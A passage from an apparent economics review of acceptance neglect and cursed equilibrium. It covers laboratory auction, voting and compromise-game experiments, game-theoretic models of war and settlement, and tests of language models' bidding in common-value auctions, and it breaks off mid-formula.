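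The other result comes from Esponda and Vespa's online appendix, where they examine the 79 people who voted incorrectly when they could not see the computers' votes. Of these, 67 seemed to follow the more common colour in the jar, follow the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or switch between the two. Some of them were evidently thinking about the other voters and still got the answer wrong, which does not fit the idea that people leave the other side out. The changing numbers of balls and voting rules did not explain the mistakes either. When Esponda and Vespa fixed them at the values in the table and gave feedback, 49% of participants voted correctly by round 40, about the same as when the numbers and rules varied.

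### Bidding against oneself

If false beliefs about others caused the mistake, bidders should do much better against opponents whose way of bidding they already know. A bidder who faces copies of herself has little reason to think that the copies' bids are unrelated to what the copies know. Cohen and Li report that Nagel and colleagues (2025) used this idea by having people bid against computer players that imitated the participant's own past behaviour. Nagel and colleagues found evidence against the literal version of cursed equilibrium.

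A person who knows she is bidding against herself could still have wrong beliefs about her copies, because she might not remember her earlier bids or might have bid without a clear rule. But if she raised her bids when her information was good, she would have to forget this completely to think that her copies don't do the same. Esponda and Vespa describe a similar experiment that Ivanov and colleagues ran in 2010. People bid against their own past strategies for an object worth the higher of the two bidders' signals, and they still bid too much. Esponda and Vespa are cautious about this result because people also overbid in auctions of that type when they know what the object is worth to them.

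### People who do allow for selection

Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) found in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* that many people take account of what others know, at least when the problem is simple, although the experiments so far might suggest that hardly anyone does. Two players choose between a safe payment and a risky option that pays each of them either more or less than that. The risky option goes ahead only if both vote for it. In some rounds their interests are opposed, so one player gains from the risky option and the other loses. In the other rounds their interests are aligned, so both gain or both lose.

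One player sees what the risky option will pay, and the other knows only whether their interests are opposed or aligned. If their interests are opposed, the uninformed player should always vote for the safe payment, since the informed partner will agree to the risky option only when it hurts the uninformed player. If their interests are aligned, the uninformed player should always vote for the risky option, because the partner will block it whenever it is bad for both. The aligned case is an example of advantageous selection, in which the other side's agreement is a sign that the deal is good.

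To measure how much people respond to their partner's information, Ali and colleagues compared these votes with votes in games where neither player was informed. The table gives the share of uninformed players who voted for the risky option. A low safe payment is below the risky option's average payment and a high one is above it.

| Interests | Safe payment | Neither player informed | Partner informed | Correct share with an informed partner |
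|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Low | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| Opposed | High | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Aligned | Low | 88% | 86% | 100% |
| Aligned | High | 8% | 33% | 100% |

The first and last rows are informative because a player who ignored his partner's information would vote the wrong way there. The partner's information moved people in the right direction in both, by 30 points in the first and 25 in the last. But 48% still took a bet they should have refused, and 67% refused one they should have taken. Only about 20% of participants voted correctly in every round.

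Ali and colleagues next replaced the partners with computers and told participants how the computers would vote. Correct votes rose from 52% to 77% in the first row and from 33% to 46% in the last, and the share of participants who made no mistakes doubled to 40%. So doubts about how other people will behave explain some of the errors.

Participants also answered a series of questions about what a computer's vote would reveal. Nearly 90% answered all of them correctly, but many then voted wrongly when they played again. Over three-quarters of those who voted wrongly had answered every question correctly. They could work through each step of the reasoning when asked, but did not combine the steps when making their own choice.

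People handled bad news better than good news even against the computers. In opposed rounds, 74% chose the safe payment every time, but in aligned rounds only 43% chose the risky option every time. Ali and colleagues think people learn from experience when to distrust a better-informed person more readily than when to trust one, because misplaced trust loses them money, whereas if they wrongly distrust him they take the safe payment and never learn what they missed.

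The experimenters tested this explanation by varying the feedback. When participants saw only their own payoffs, 78% then behaved correctly in opposed rounds and 63% in aligned ones. When participants also saw how their partner had voted and what the risky option would have paid, those shares were 82% and 76%. The extra information made a statistically significant difference only in the aligned rounds, as the explanation predicts.

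One likely reason people did better here than in the takeover problem or the voting task is that the game states the conflict of interest outright. A participant who knows that her partner wins when she loses hardly needs to reason further. In the takeover problem, both sides can gain from a sale, so the buyer has to work out for herself that the seller's agreement is bad news.

Evidence about attention falls between the two accounts. According to Ali and colleagues, Brocas and colleagues (2014) tracked participants' mouse movements to record which payoffs they looked at in games with private information. The results supported theories in which players attend imperfectly to the relevant information. A player who never looks at what the other side stands to gain can't work out when the other side will agree. She lacks information about another person, but not necessarily because she has a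 false belief about him.

### How much of the error each account explains

In experiments that can separate the two, difficulty reasoning through cases accounts for more of the error than misjudging other people. People still make the mistake when there is no other person, when they fully know the rule a computer follows, and when the opponent copies the bidder. In the voting task, where nobody had to guess how the others would behave, letting participants see the votes reduced failures from 79% to 22%, so nearly three-quarters of the failures came from having to reason about votes that had not yet happened.

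Beliefs about other people play a smaller part in the mistake. In Ali and colleagues' game, replacing human partners with predictable computers removed about half of the errors in opposed rounds (48% to 23%) and about a fifth in aligned rounds (67% to 54%). These reductions are probably larger than the effect of false beliefs alone, because telling participants how the computer would vote also did part of their reasoning for them.

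The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be added up. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that uncertainty causes 40% to 70% of the difficulty, but this is a share of the difficulty of reasoning through cases, because the firms in their task sell by a fixed rule and there is nobody to misjudge.

### Which presentation helps most

The next table compares the changes that reduced the error. The baselines differ, so the size of each gain is only a rough guide.

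| Change | Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worked examples in the instructions | Charness and Levin, 100 card values | 8% | 26% |
| Two possible values instead of 100 | Charness and Levin | 8% | 30% |
| Two certain firms instead of one uncertain firm | Martínez-Marquina and colleagues | 20% | 42% |
| Computer with a known rule instead of a person | Ali and colleagues, all votes correct | 20% | 40% |
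| Detailed feedback after each round | Esponda and Vespa | 21% | 50% |
| Lotteries instead of bids | Charness and Levin, cards worth 0 or 99 | 30% to 59% | 85% |
| Others' votes visible before the choice | Esponda and Vespa | 21% | 78% |

The share of correct choices rose most when people could see what the others had done. It was highest with lotteries, but it also started higher there, and lotteries leave people with almost nothing to work out.

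Easier presentations improve people's choices more than they teach people to choose well without them. Most of the people who voted correctly after seeing the computers' votes failed when they had to vote without seeing them. Practice with simpler versions helped somewhat with harder ones. Participants who had played with two card values bid zero 13 to 15 percentage points more often when they moved on to 100 values, and 25 rounds with a single known firm raised success with an uncertain one by eight points.

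A buyer who has to name a price before the seller answers can still limit her attention to the cases in which he would accept. In a later paper, *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa restricted the problem to the cases in which the participant's choice affects her payoff, and found that this changed choices in a range of problems, including auctions where people overbid. For a takeover bid of 60, that means considering only companies worth 60 or less to their owners. The buyer could also write out what she would gain or lose on each of these companies, as the lotteries did for the cards, so that she doesn't have to rely on imagining the seller's answer.

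## Does the mistake produce more fighting or less?

Acceptance neglect can produce more fighting or less, depending on whether fighting or settling needs both sides' agreement. A bet needs two willing players, and some wars may too. In a lawsuit, either party can insist on a trial, so settling needs both sides' agreement. Someone who overlooks what the other side's agreement reveals will agree too often, which leads to too many fights when fighting needs both sides' agreement and too many settlements when settling does.

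### One conflict under two rules

Suppose two players are in a dispute. Each knows her own strength, a number from 0 to 1, but knows only that her rival's is equally likely to be any number in that range. If they settle, each gets 0.5. If they fight, the stronger gets 0.9 and the weaker gets nothing, so fighting destroys a tenth of the total payoff.

A fully cursed player, who thinks her rival's choices have nothing to do with his strength, expects to win with probability s, her own strength. War is then worth 0.9s to her, which is more than 0.5 if s is above 0.556. She uses this cutoff under both rules because she draws no conclusion from her rival's willingness to fight or settle.

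Suppose first that war breaks out only if both sides choose to fight. Two fully cursed players then go to war when both have strengths above 0.556, which happens in 0.444 × 0.444 = 19.8% of cases.

A rational player, meaning one who meets the Bayesian benchmark, notices that her choice matters only if her rival is willing to fight, and that willing rivals are strong. If her strength is 0.6 and her rival fights only when his is above 0.556, she beats only a tenth of the rivals she could end up fighting. War is worth 0.09 to her, so she should settle. Against such rivals, she should fight only if her strength is above 0.802. But if everyone adopts that cutoff, the best reply is a cutoff of 0.912, and the cutoff keeps rising in this way. No cutoff below 1 is stable, because the weakest player still willing to fight would face only stronger opponents, so rational players never fight.

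If either side can start a war, two fully cursed players keep the peace only when both have strengths below 0.556. This happens in 30.9% of cases, so they fight in the other 69.1%.

A rational player's choice now matters only if her rival offers to settle, and rivals who offer to settle are weak. If her strength is 0.5 and her rival settles only when his is below 0.556, she beats 90% of the rivals who would settle. War against them is worth 0.81 to her, not the 0.45 it seemed to be worth, so she should fight. Against such rivals, she should offer to settle only if her strength is below 0.309. If everyone adopts that cutoff, the best reply is a cutoff of 0.171, and repeating this reasoning lowers the cutoff to 0. The strongest type still offering to settle could always do better by attacking, because everyone else who offers is weaker, so rational players always fight.

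| How often the players fight | War needs both sides | Either side can start a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both rational | 0% | 100% |
| Both fully cursed | 19.8% | 69.1% |

A partly cursed player falls between these extremes, but the mistake affects how often she fights only if she ignores much of what her rival's consent reveals. If both players have a χ of 0.8 and war needs both sides, their cutoff is 0.694 and they fight in 9.3% of cases. If either side can start a war, their cutoff is 0.444 and they fight in 80.2% of cases. With a χ of 0.4, they never fight under the first rule and always fight under the second, just as rational players would.

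### The compromise game

Betting games test the first rule, under which the risky outcome needs both players' agreement. In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2008) tested the second, under which either player can force a conflict. They point out that the safe outcome is then the one that needs agreement.

Their 56 subjects were Princeton students, who played 40 rounds with a new, randomly chosen partner each time. Each player received a strength from 1 to 100 and chose to fight or retreat. If either fought, the stronger got 95 points and the weaker got 5. If both retreated, each got a compromise payoff of 50 points in some sessions and 40 in others. On a scale where winning is worth 1 and losing 0, these payoffs are 0.50 and 0.39. The two players chose simultaneously in half of the rounds. In the other half, one chose first, and the other saw that choice, but not the first player's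 strength, before choosing.

The unravelling argument applies to every version, so rational players should always fight, whatever their attitudes to risk. It requires only that they prefer winning to compromising and compromising to losing.

The subjects chose to fight about 60% of the time. Players with strengths below 20 almost always retreated. Almost everyone fought with a strength above 60 if the compromise payoff was 0.39, or above 70 if it was 0.50. Over 97% of choices were consistent with each player having a fixed cutoff, fighting above it and retreating below it, so people understood that a stronger player has more reason to fight. But they set their cutoffs too high and so fought too rarely. In the table below, the most profitable cutoff is the one that would have earned the most given how the other subjects played.

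| Role | Compromise payoff | Chose to fight | Median cutoff | Fully cursed cutoff | Most profitable cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.39 | 65.7% | 37.5 | 39 | 17 |
| Simultaneous | 0.50 | 57.3% | 45.5 | 50 | 26 |
| First mover | 0.39 | 58.9% | 42.5 | 39 | 15 |
| First mover | 0.50 | 53.8% | 42 | 50 | 18 |
| Second mover | 0.39 | 64.3% | 36 | 39 | 18 |
| Second mover | 0.50 | 56.6% | 38 | 50 | 26 |

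When players chose simultaneously, the median cutoffs were close to those of a fully cursed player, whose cutoff equals the compromise payoff. The most profitable cutoffs were about half as high. For example, if rivals retreat only with strengths below 45, a player with a strength of 23 beats about half of those who retreat, so fighting is at least as good for her as a compromise payoff of 0.50.

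A player with a strength of 10 was right to retreat in this population, because enough stronger rivals also retreated. Carrillo and Palfrey estimate that 20% of cutoffs were within 5 points of the most profitable one, 7% were more than 5 points too low, and 73% were more than 5 points too high.

A compromise requires both players to retreat, so it is rarer than an individual retreat. The rates for simultaneous play imply that two randomly chosen players would both retreat in about 18% of rounds with the higher compromise payoff and 12% with the lower one.

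### A lower compromise payoff, and moving second

People fought 64% of the time when the compromise payoff was 0.39 and 56% of the time when it was 0.50. A fully cursed player would also fight more often when the payoff is lower, because she compares it with her own chance of winning, whereas a rational player would always fight at either payoff.

The lower compromise payoff also helps to rule out generosity as the reason people retreat. Two players who compromise get 0.39 each, or 0.78 in total, while a fight always pays out 1. If everyone always fights over many rounds with random strengths, players earn about the same as each other and more than they would by compromising. A fair-minded player would therefore have good reason to fight every time, but people still retreated more than a third of the time.

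Carrillo and Palfrey point out that aversion to inequality and concern for the other player's earnings both predict that people will either always fight or always retreat, whatever their strength, but the subjects did neither. If people were returning favours, second movers should have fought less after seeing the first mover retreat, but they fought slightly more.

The difference between first and second movers is small. It isn't statistically significant in the raw fight rates, and is only marginally significant after Carrillo and Palfrey control for the strengths players happened to receive. But it appears at both compromise payoffs, and the median cutoffs differ in the same direction, by 6.5 and 4 points.

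Second movers, who had already seen their rival retreat, did only a little better than first movers, who had to imagine it. Seeing the votes helped more in Esponda and Vespa's task. One likely reason is that a split vote in that task revealed the correct answer, whereas a retreat shows only that the rival is probably weak, and the second mover still has to estimate how weak.

The subjects did not clearly learn to fight more. Fight rates rose between the first and last ten rounds in four of the six conditions, but fell slightly in the other two and stayed well below 100% in all six. Players saw their rival's strength after each round, and in the sequential version they played both roles. But their experience as second movers, who know that their rival has retreated, did not noticeably improve their choices as first movers.

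### Which models fit the compromise game?

No single model reproduces all of these results. Carrillo and Palfrey compared four, and the one that fitted best overall, and in three of the four treatments, combined cursedness with quantal response, the assumption that people make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more. They estimated χ at 0.85 on all the data and between 0.75 and 0.97 in the separate treatments. A rival model with the same number of parameters fitted much worse overall, so the extra parameter alone does not explain the combined model's success.

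Cursedness alone predicts that everyone will use the same cutoff, no higher than the compromise payoff, but people often retreated with strengths above that payoff. It also wrongly predicts no difference between first and second movers.

Quantal response explains that difference. A first mover's choice makes no difference if the second mover fights, so a bad choice reduces her average payoff by less. The second mover chooses only after the first has retreated, so his choice always counts and he should choose more carefully. This explanation doesn't require second movers to draw better inferences, and the experiment can't show whether they do. But quantal response alone predicts that weak players fight more than they do.

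The cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, predicts that cutoffs will bunch around a few values, one for each level of reasoning, but the actual cutoffs were spread smoothly over a wide range. The model also predicts no difference between first and second movers.

The high estimate of χ may reflect risk aversion as well as neglect, since all four models assume that players are risk-neutral. Risk aversion can't make compromise an equilibrium, but it gives a player who expects many rivals to retreat a reason to set a higher cutoff than the one that earns the most money. The published version, *The Compromise Game* (2009), reports the same pattern of frequent compromise and, like the working paper, treats the findings as anomalies that limited reasoning might explain.

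### Do wars start because both sides expect to win?

A popular explanation of war, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey put forward, is that countries fight when both expect to do better in a war than in a settlement. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational leaders would not act on such expectations. A rival's readiness to fight is evidence that he is stronger than expected, so each leader should lower her estimate of her own chances until at least one of them prefers to settle. They prove that war cannot occur for this reason if it wastes resources, the leaders start from the same prior beliefs, and both know when war is about to occur. The proof also assumes that either side can always prevent war by choosing a settlement. Fey and Ramsay made this assumption to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and later described such settings as a thought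 experiment, not a realistic model of conflict.

The objection applies to the rational players in the first column of the war table, who never fight. Under the same rule, two fully cursed players fight in the 19.8% of cases where both expect more than 0.5 from war. So if war requires both sides to choose it, mutual optimism is a reasonable explanation of wars between leaders who make this mistake.

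Fey and Ramsay extend their result to leaders who ignore bad news or are inattentive. But these leaders must still recognise when war is about to happen, and therefore what kind of rival they face. A fully cursed leader sees that her rival is willing to fight but learns nothing about his strength from it.

In many conflicts either side can start a war alone, so peace requires both to hold back. Fey and Ramsay (2011) analyse such conflicts in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. A leader's decision matters only if her rival is holding back, so she should estimate her chances of winning on that assumption. This inference can lead pessimistic leaders to start wars and optimistic leaders to accept settlements, and Fey and Ramsay show that war can occur even if neither side is optimistic.

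The second column of the war table shows how weak the link becomes. Rational players fight every time, but both are optimistic in only 19.8% of those wars, and neither is in 30.9%. Fully cursed players fight whenever at least one side is optimistic. Because this rule doesn't require optimism on both sides, an observer who found an optimistic leader behind every war might mistake this for support for Blainey.

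### What people infer when a rival refuses to back down

In most crises the two sides act in turn, so each can learn from the other's last move. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, measured this learning by asking players directly. In their game, player 1 can challenge player 2 or leave things as they are. If challenged, player 2 can resist or give way. If player 2 resists, player 1 can fight or back down. Each player's payoff from war is 0.5 plus a value that only that player knows and that is zero on average. Player 1 loses 0.1 or 0.3 by backing down, depending on the session.

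After the rival's move, each of the 96 subjects guessed the rival's private value and earned more for a closer guess. Since the values average zero, a guess of zero means the subject learned nothing from the move.

| What the rival did | Rival's average value, low cost | Average guess, low cost | Rival's average value, high cost | Average guess, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
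| Did not challenge | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.87 | −1.44 |
| Resisted | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Gave way | −1.93 | −1.19 | −1.88 | −1.36 |

People's guesses moved in the right direction but usually not far enough. When a rival refused to back down, player 1's guess moved about three-quarters of the way from zero to the true average. When the rival gave way, the guess moved only 60% to 75% of the way, partly because about a third of the guesses were exactly zero. Guesses about challengers moved far enough, and in the low-cost sessions they were slightly too high.

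Tingley and Wang see this cautious updating as evidence that people underestimate how much a rival's actions depend on the rival's private information, as in cursed equilibrium. The error is modest compared with the near-total neglect in many bidding experiments, perhaps because the subjects had seen the rival's move and the experimenters had asked them what it meant.

The game is also a weak test of whether the mistake changes what people do. Player 1's payoff from war depends only on her own private value, so her guess about a rival who resists should not affect whether she fights. Player 2's guess about the challenger does matter, because it helps him predict whether she will fight if he resists. People updated most accurately in this role, perhaps because they think harder about a rival's motives when their own decision depends on them.

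The choices that Tingley and Wang's *Supplementary Material* (2010) reports make it possible to compare the amount of fighting with the rational prediction.

| | Low cost, predicted | Low cost, observed | High cost, predicted | High cost, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 challenges | 100% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Player 2 resists a challenge | 77% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| Player 1 fights if player 2 resists | 65% | 83% | 100% | 91% |
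| War, from multiplying the three rates | 50% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

The total amount of fighting was almost exactly what rational play would produce. In the low-cost sessions, two departures from rational play cancelled out. When backing down costs little, every player 1 should challenge in the hope that player 2 gives way, then back down if he resists and her own value is low. The subjects bluffed less than this, so fewer of them challenged, but those who did were more likely to fight.

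Governments make these decisions in groups. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules in a crisis game, and again found departures from the standard equilibrium. Their model explains group decisions by private differences in how members value the outcomes, and assumes that members have correct expectations about their opponents. Such departures therefore don't show on their own that people neglect what a rival's move reveals.

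### Who pays for the mistake?

As in the takeover problem, a mistake that hurts the person who makes it can still raise the two sides' combined payoff. The table gives each player's average payoff in the original war example, where settling gives a player 0.5 and war gives the stronger side 0.9. The last two rows cover a match between a fully cursed player and a rational one who has learned to expect the cursed player's cutoff and responds optimally.

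| Average payoff per player | War needs both sides | Either side can start a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both rational | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Both fully cursed | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| One of each: the rational player | 0.518 | 0.493 |
| One of each: the fully cursed player | 0.474 | 0.424 |

Under both rules, a player facing a fully cursed rival earns about 0.027 less if she too ignores what consent reveals.

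Whether the mistake hurts the two players together depends on whether one side can start a war alone. If war needs both sides, the mistake causes wars that waste resources, and both players would do better if both stopped making it. If either side can start a war, the mistake prevents some of those wars. One player who learns to avoid it then gains 0.027 and leaves her rival worse off, but if both learn, they fight every time and each ends up with 0.450 instead of 0.465.

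The mistake's social effect depends on both the consent rule and whether the thing people agree to too readily creates or destroys value. A sale in the takeover problem creates value. In the compromise game with a payoff of 0.39, a compromise destroys 22% of what the players could have shared. About 12% of simultaneous rounds would end in compromise, so the subjects gave up roughly 2.6% of their possible earnings as a group. With a payoff of 0.50, the total is the same whatever happens, and players whose cutoffs were too high lost money to those who chose better.

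Neither compromise payoff, 0.39 or 0.50, makes peace more valuable than war. Carrillo and Palfrey acknowledge that their numbers fit competing firms or candidates deciding whether to debate better than they fit wars and lawsuits, where fighting is wasteful. They preferred a lower compromise payoff partly because it gave the best chance to the prediction that everyone fights. People would probably compromise more often if peace paid more, judging by the difference between the results at 0.39 and 0.50, but the experiment did not test higher payoffs.

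A lawsuit would have all of these features, since either party can insist on a trial, each knows something about the strength of its own case, and a settlement would save the money a trial costs. Litigants who neglect what an offer to settle reveals about the other side's case would go to trial less often than rational ones, and the two sides together would be better off. But the party with the stronger case would be worse off, having accepted terms that the other side offered because its own case was weak.

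## Do language models overpay when winning is bad news?

At least one model does. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o lost money on average when it won first-price auctions for an object of uncertain value, and it lost more when it had more rivals. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bid against one another in auctions modelled on laboratory experiments. The September 2026 revision compares people with five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B.

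### How the auctions work

Each bidder is a separate copy of the model, instructed to earn as much as possible in the long run. In the common-value auctions, the object is worth the same to everyone, but no bidder knows how much. Each sees an estimate equal to the true value plus its own random error. The instructions explain this and say that the winner will receive the true value, whatever its estimate was. In each of the 15 rounds, the model writes a plan, bids, learns the outcome and everyone's bids, and notes what it might change.

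In the 2025 version, the true value lies between 20 and 79, and each bidder's estimate is off by at most 20 in either direction. As in the auctions with people, the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, so the winner has to correct for an estimate that is probably too high.

That correction grows with the number of bidders. With n bidders, the largest error averages (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the maximum possible error. If the maximum is 20, the average is 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven.

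### What the deviation scores measure

Shah and colleagues score each type of auction by its scaled mean absolute deviation, a percentage that measures how far bids were from the theoretical ones. In private-value auctions, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to it, the score is the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, divided by the average theoretical bid. If three bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, have values spread evenly from 0 to 99, each should bid two-thirds of its value, so the theoretical bids average 33. GPT-4o scored 27.6% in first-price private-value auctions, which would be an average miss of about 9 in this example.

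For common-value auctions, the score uses profits instead of bids. When the winner paid its own bid, GPT-4o was further from the theory than people were, with a score of 60.0% against their 47.6%, and GPT-5-mini was closer, at 30.2%.

GPT-5-mini made almost no errors when values were private. Its error score was below 1.4% in all three types of sealed-bid auction and as low as 0.08% in one, and all 87 of its first-price bids were within 2% of the theoretical bid. The remaining error occurs when a bidder has to allow for what winning reveals.

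One would expect this of a bidder with acceptance neglect, but the gap between 0.08% and 30.2% exaggerates the difference because the two scores measure different things. A profit is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small percentage error in a bid can produce a large one in the profit. If an object is worth 50 and a bidder who should pay 42 pays 45, her bid is 7% too high, but her profit is 38% too low.

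The right bid is also harder to work out when the winner pays her own bid for an object of common value, because she has to allow for the bad news in winning and then lower her bid further to leave herself a profit. A model could get the first step right and the second wrong. The score measures only the size of an error, so 30.2% does not show whether GPT-5-mini bid too much or too little.

### Winners' losses

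Profits show whether the winner overpaid, and the results for GPT-4o are clear. Shah and colleagues ran common-value auctions with four to seven copies of the model and recorded what the winner earned.

| Bidders | Winner pays its own bid: average profit | Winners who made a profit | Winner pays the second-highest bid: average profit | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
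| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

No attitude to risk makes these first-price bids sensible, because a bidder can always avoid losses by subtracting the largest possible error from its estimate. The losses grow with the number of bidders, as they do for people. Shah and colleagues cite Kagel and Levin's experiment, in which they say human winners lost an average of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. Those amounts are hard to reconcile with Thaler's account of the same experiment, in which small groups made a profit, so it is safer to compare how losses change with the number of bidders than to compare their size.

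Some of GPT-4o's first-price losses probably come from a general tendency to bid too high rather than from neglect. With private values, where winning reveals nothing about what the object is worth to the bidder, 86% of its first-price bids that missed the theoretical bid by more than 2% were too high. A bidder that regularly leaves itself too little profit will lose money when the object may also be worth less than it seems.

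The second-price results are better evidence because when GPT-4o errs in those auctions, it usually bids too low. With private values, 81% of its wrong second-price bids were too low, whereas 92% of people's were too high. Underbidding should have protected GPT-4o from the winner's curse, and with four bidders it did, but with six or seven the winners still lost almost 3 on average.

### How reliable the comparison is

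The claim that GPT-4o does worse than people depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The main comparison uses a temperature of 0.5.

| GPT-4o's temperature | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.0% | 35.5% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
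| 1.0 | 42.9% | 33.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |

At the other two temperatures, GPT-4o's first-price score is below the human figure of 47.6%. Its score for first-price auctions with private values hardly changes with temperature, so the instability seems specific to the common-value auctions. Small samples may be one reason. The private-value scores in the table come from 270 to 300 bids each, while the first-price common-value scores come from 96 auctions at a temperature of 0.5 and only 30 at each of the others. Most of the common-value results for the other models also come from about 30 auctions.

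GPT-4o deviates more in common-value auctions when the winner pays its own bid than when it pays the second-highest bid. This finding holds up better, since the difference appeared at every temperature and also in the other four models and in people.

Shah and colleagues did not have the original human bids, so they reconstructed the human scores from the averages and other summary statistics published in earlier experiments. They give a range for the error this might introduce in the private-value auctions, but not in the common-value auctions. They chose not to run statistical tests comparing the models with people, because a test would treat the reconstructed scores as if they were data.

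The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ too much to support a general statement about language models. Llama-3-8B, the weakest, had scores above 38% in every private-value format, so its common-value results are hard to interpret. A model that bids badly when it knows what the object is worth to it will also bid badly when it doesn't, whether or not it ignores what winning implies about the object's value.

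### Do better instructions help?

In the 2025 version, Shah and colleagues tried adding six kinds of advice to the instructions for GPT-4 models bidding in second-price auctions with private values. The right strategy in these auctions is to bid exactly what the object is worth to the bidder. They measured how well the bids fit this strategy with R², a statistic that is 1 when every bid is right and can be negative when the bids are far off.

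| Addition to the instructions | Fit to the right strategy (R²) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| The choices set out as a menu | 0.53 |
| A description of an equivalent auction with a rising price | 0.30 |
| An explanation of what it means to be neutral about risk | 0.40 |
| A prompt to consider what a higher or a lower bid would change | 0.84 |
| The right strategy | 0.95 |
| A false strategy: bid half the value | −0.83 |

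Changing the wording, language or currency had little effect on the bids, but advice about how to reason had a large effect. The prompt to consider a higher or a lower bid is the most interesting, because it improved the bids without revealing the answer. The false advice still harmed bidding in later rounds, when some bidders raised their bids but never reached the right strategy.

Experiments with private values can't show whether such prompts cure the winner's curse, because a bidder with a private value has nothing to infer from winning. A fully cursed bidder could compare a higher bid with a lower one carefully and still get the answer wrong, because she would use the wrong value for the object in both calculations. A prompt for common-value auctions would have to ask what the object is worth if every other bidder's estimate is lower. Shah and colleagues (2025) did not test such a prompt.

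GPT-4o also showed no sign of learning in the private-value auctions. In the first-price version, its average deviation was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five of the 15 rounds.

### Why the textbook takeover problem is a poor test

Bidders in an auction must also decide how much profit to aim for, which makes acceptance neglect harder to isolate. The takeover problem makes this easier because the buyer faces one seller who follows a simple rule. A brief search, including work from 2026, found no test of the takeover problem itself on a language model, though one may exist.

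A test of language models should not use the original version of the problem, because its answer, zero, has been in print for decades. Thaler reprinted the problem in an economics journal in 1988, and Collins's *Bounded awareness*, a chapter of free online course notes, gives both the problem and the usual bids of $50 to $75. Language models were probably trained on pages like these, so a model that bids zero may have worked out what the seller's acceptance implies, or it may be repeating a well-known answer.

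A model can also bid zero out of general wariness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put language models in a market where experts know which service a customer needs and the customer doesn't. Most of the model customers stayed away when no rule made experts liable for inadequate service, and all of them took part when there was such a rule. Staying away was often wise, because in one version the experts always intended to cheat unless their instructions told them to care about others. But the customers did not respond to the experts' prices as the standard theory predicts, so they do not seem to have worked out which experts had a reason to cheat. Customers like these would get the original takeover problem right but miss profitable purchases elsewhere.

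### A better test

A better test would use problems in which neglect changes the bid in different directions, as Holt and Sherman's three designs do. The table shows how four kinds of buyer would bid in them.

| Company's value to its owner | Buyer who makes no mistake | Buyer with a χ of 0.5 | Buyer who bids 15% too much | Buyer who offers the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
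| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The first design alone cannot distinguish a buyer who only half accounts for what the seller's acceptance reveals from one who simply bids too much, because both offer 3.45. In the second design, their offers move in opposite directions.

Some language models favour high bids even when winning tells them nothing about the value of what they are buying. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small open models a private value and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. The best bid has the highest product of the chance of winning and the profit from winning, so a calculator can find it exactly. When the models chose wrongly, they leaned towards the highest bid on the menu, sometimes after their own written calculations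 had ranked another bid first. Arithmetic errors were rare in five of the six models. In one market, with limited reasoning, the wrong choices lost between 7% and 17% of the profit from the best bids. A researcher who saw only these high bids could easily mistake them for acceptance neglect.

The numbers should be new as well, since Holt and Sherman's are also in print. One way is to change how much more the company is worth to the buyer. Suppose it is worth 40% more to her than to its owner, and the lowest possible value to the owner is 60. The best bid is 60/(2 − 1.4) = 100, whether the highest value is 110, 140 or 260. Raising the top of the range adds only companies whose owners would refuse 100 anyway, so a buyer who conditions on acceptance can ignore them. A fully cursed buyer includes them in her average and would bid 89.50, 100 and 142 respectively. The test is whether a model's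 bid changes when the top of the range does, and the model cannot pass by remembering the answer zero.

### The seller and the lotteries

The seller should be a computer program that follows a rule stated in the instructions, as in Holt and Sherman's experiment. Then uncertainty about what the seller will do could not explain a model's wrong bids. A second version could use another copy of the model as the seller, and any extra error would come from what the model expects of its counterpart. Tan's takeover game, in which both sides have private information, would be a natural extension.

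The instructions should also ask for the bid with the highest expected profit. Otherwise a cautious bid might reflect an attitude to risk.

The experimenter should then describe the same bids as lotteries, as Charness and Levin did with people. In the first design, a bid of 3.00 gives a one-in-three chance of buying the company, with an average gain of 0.375 if the purchase goes through. A bid of 3.45 gives a 43% chance, with an average gain of about 0.26 if the purchase goes through. If a model chooses the better lottery but bids 3.45 in the takeover version, it has trouble working out the results from the rules. If it chooses the worse lottery too, it has some other problem, such as the preference for high bids that Khaleti and colleagues found.

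### Reading cursedness from a bid

The bid formula for a cursed buyer also works in reverse. If the company is worth 50% more to the buyer, its value to the owner is between X and X + R, and she bids b, then

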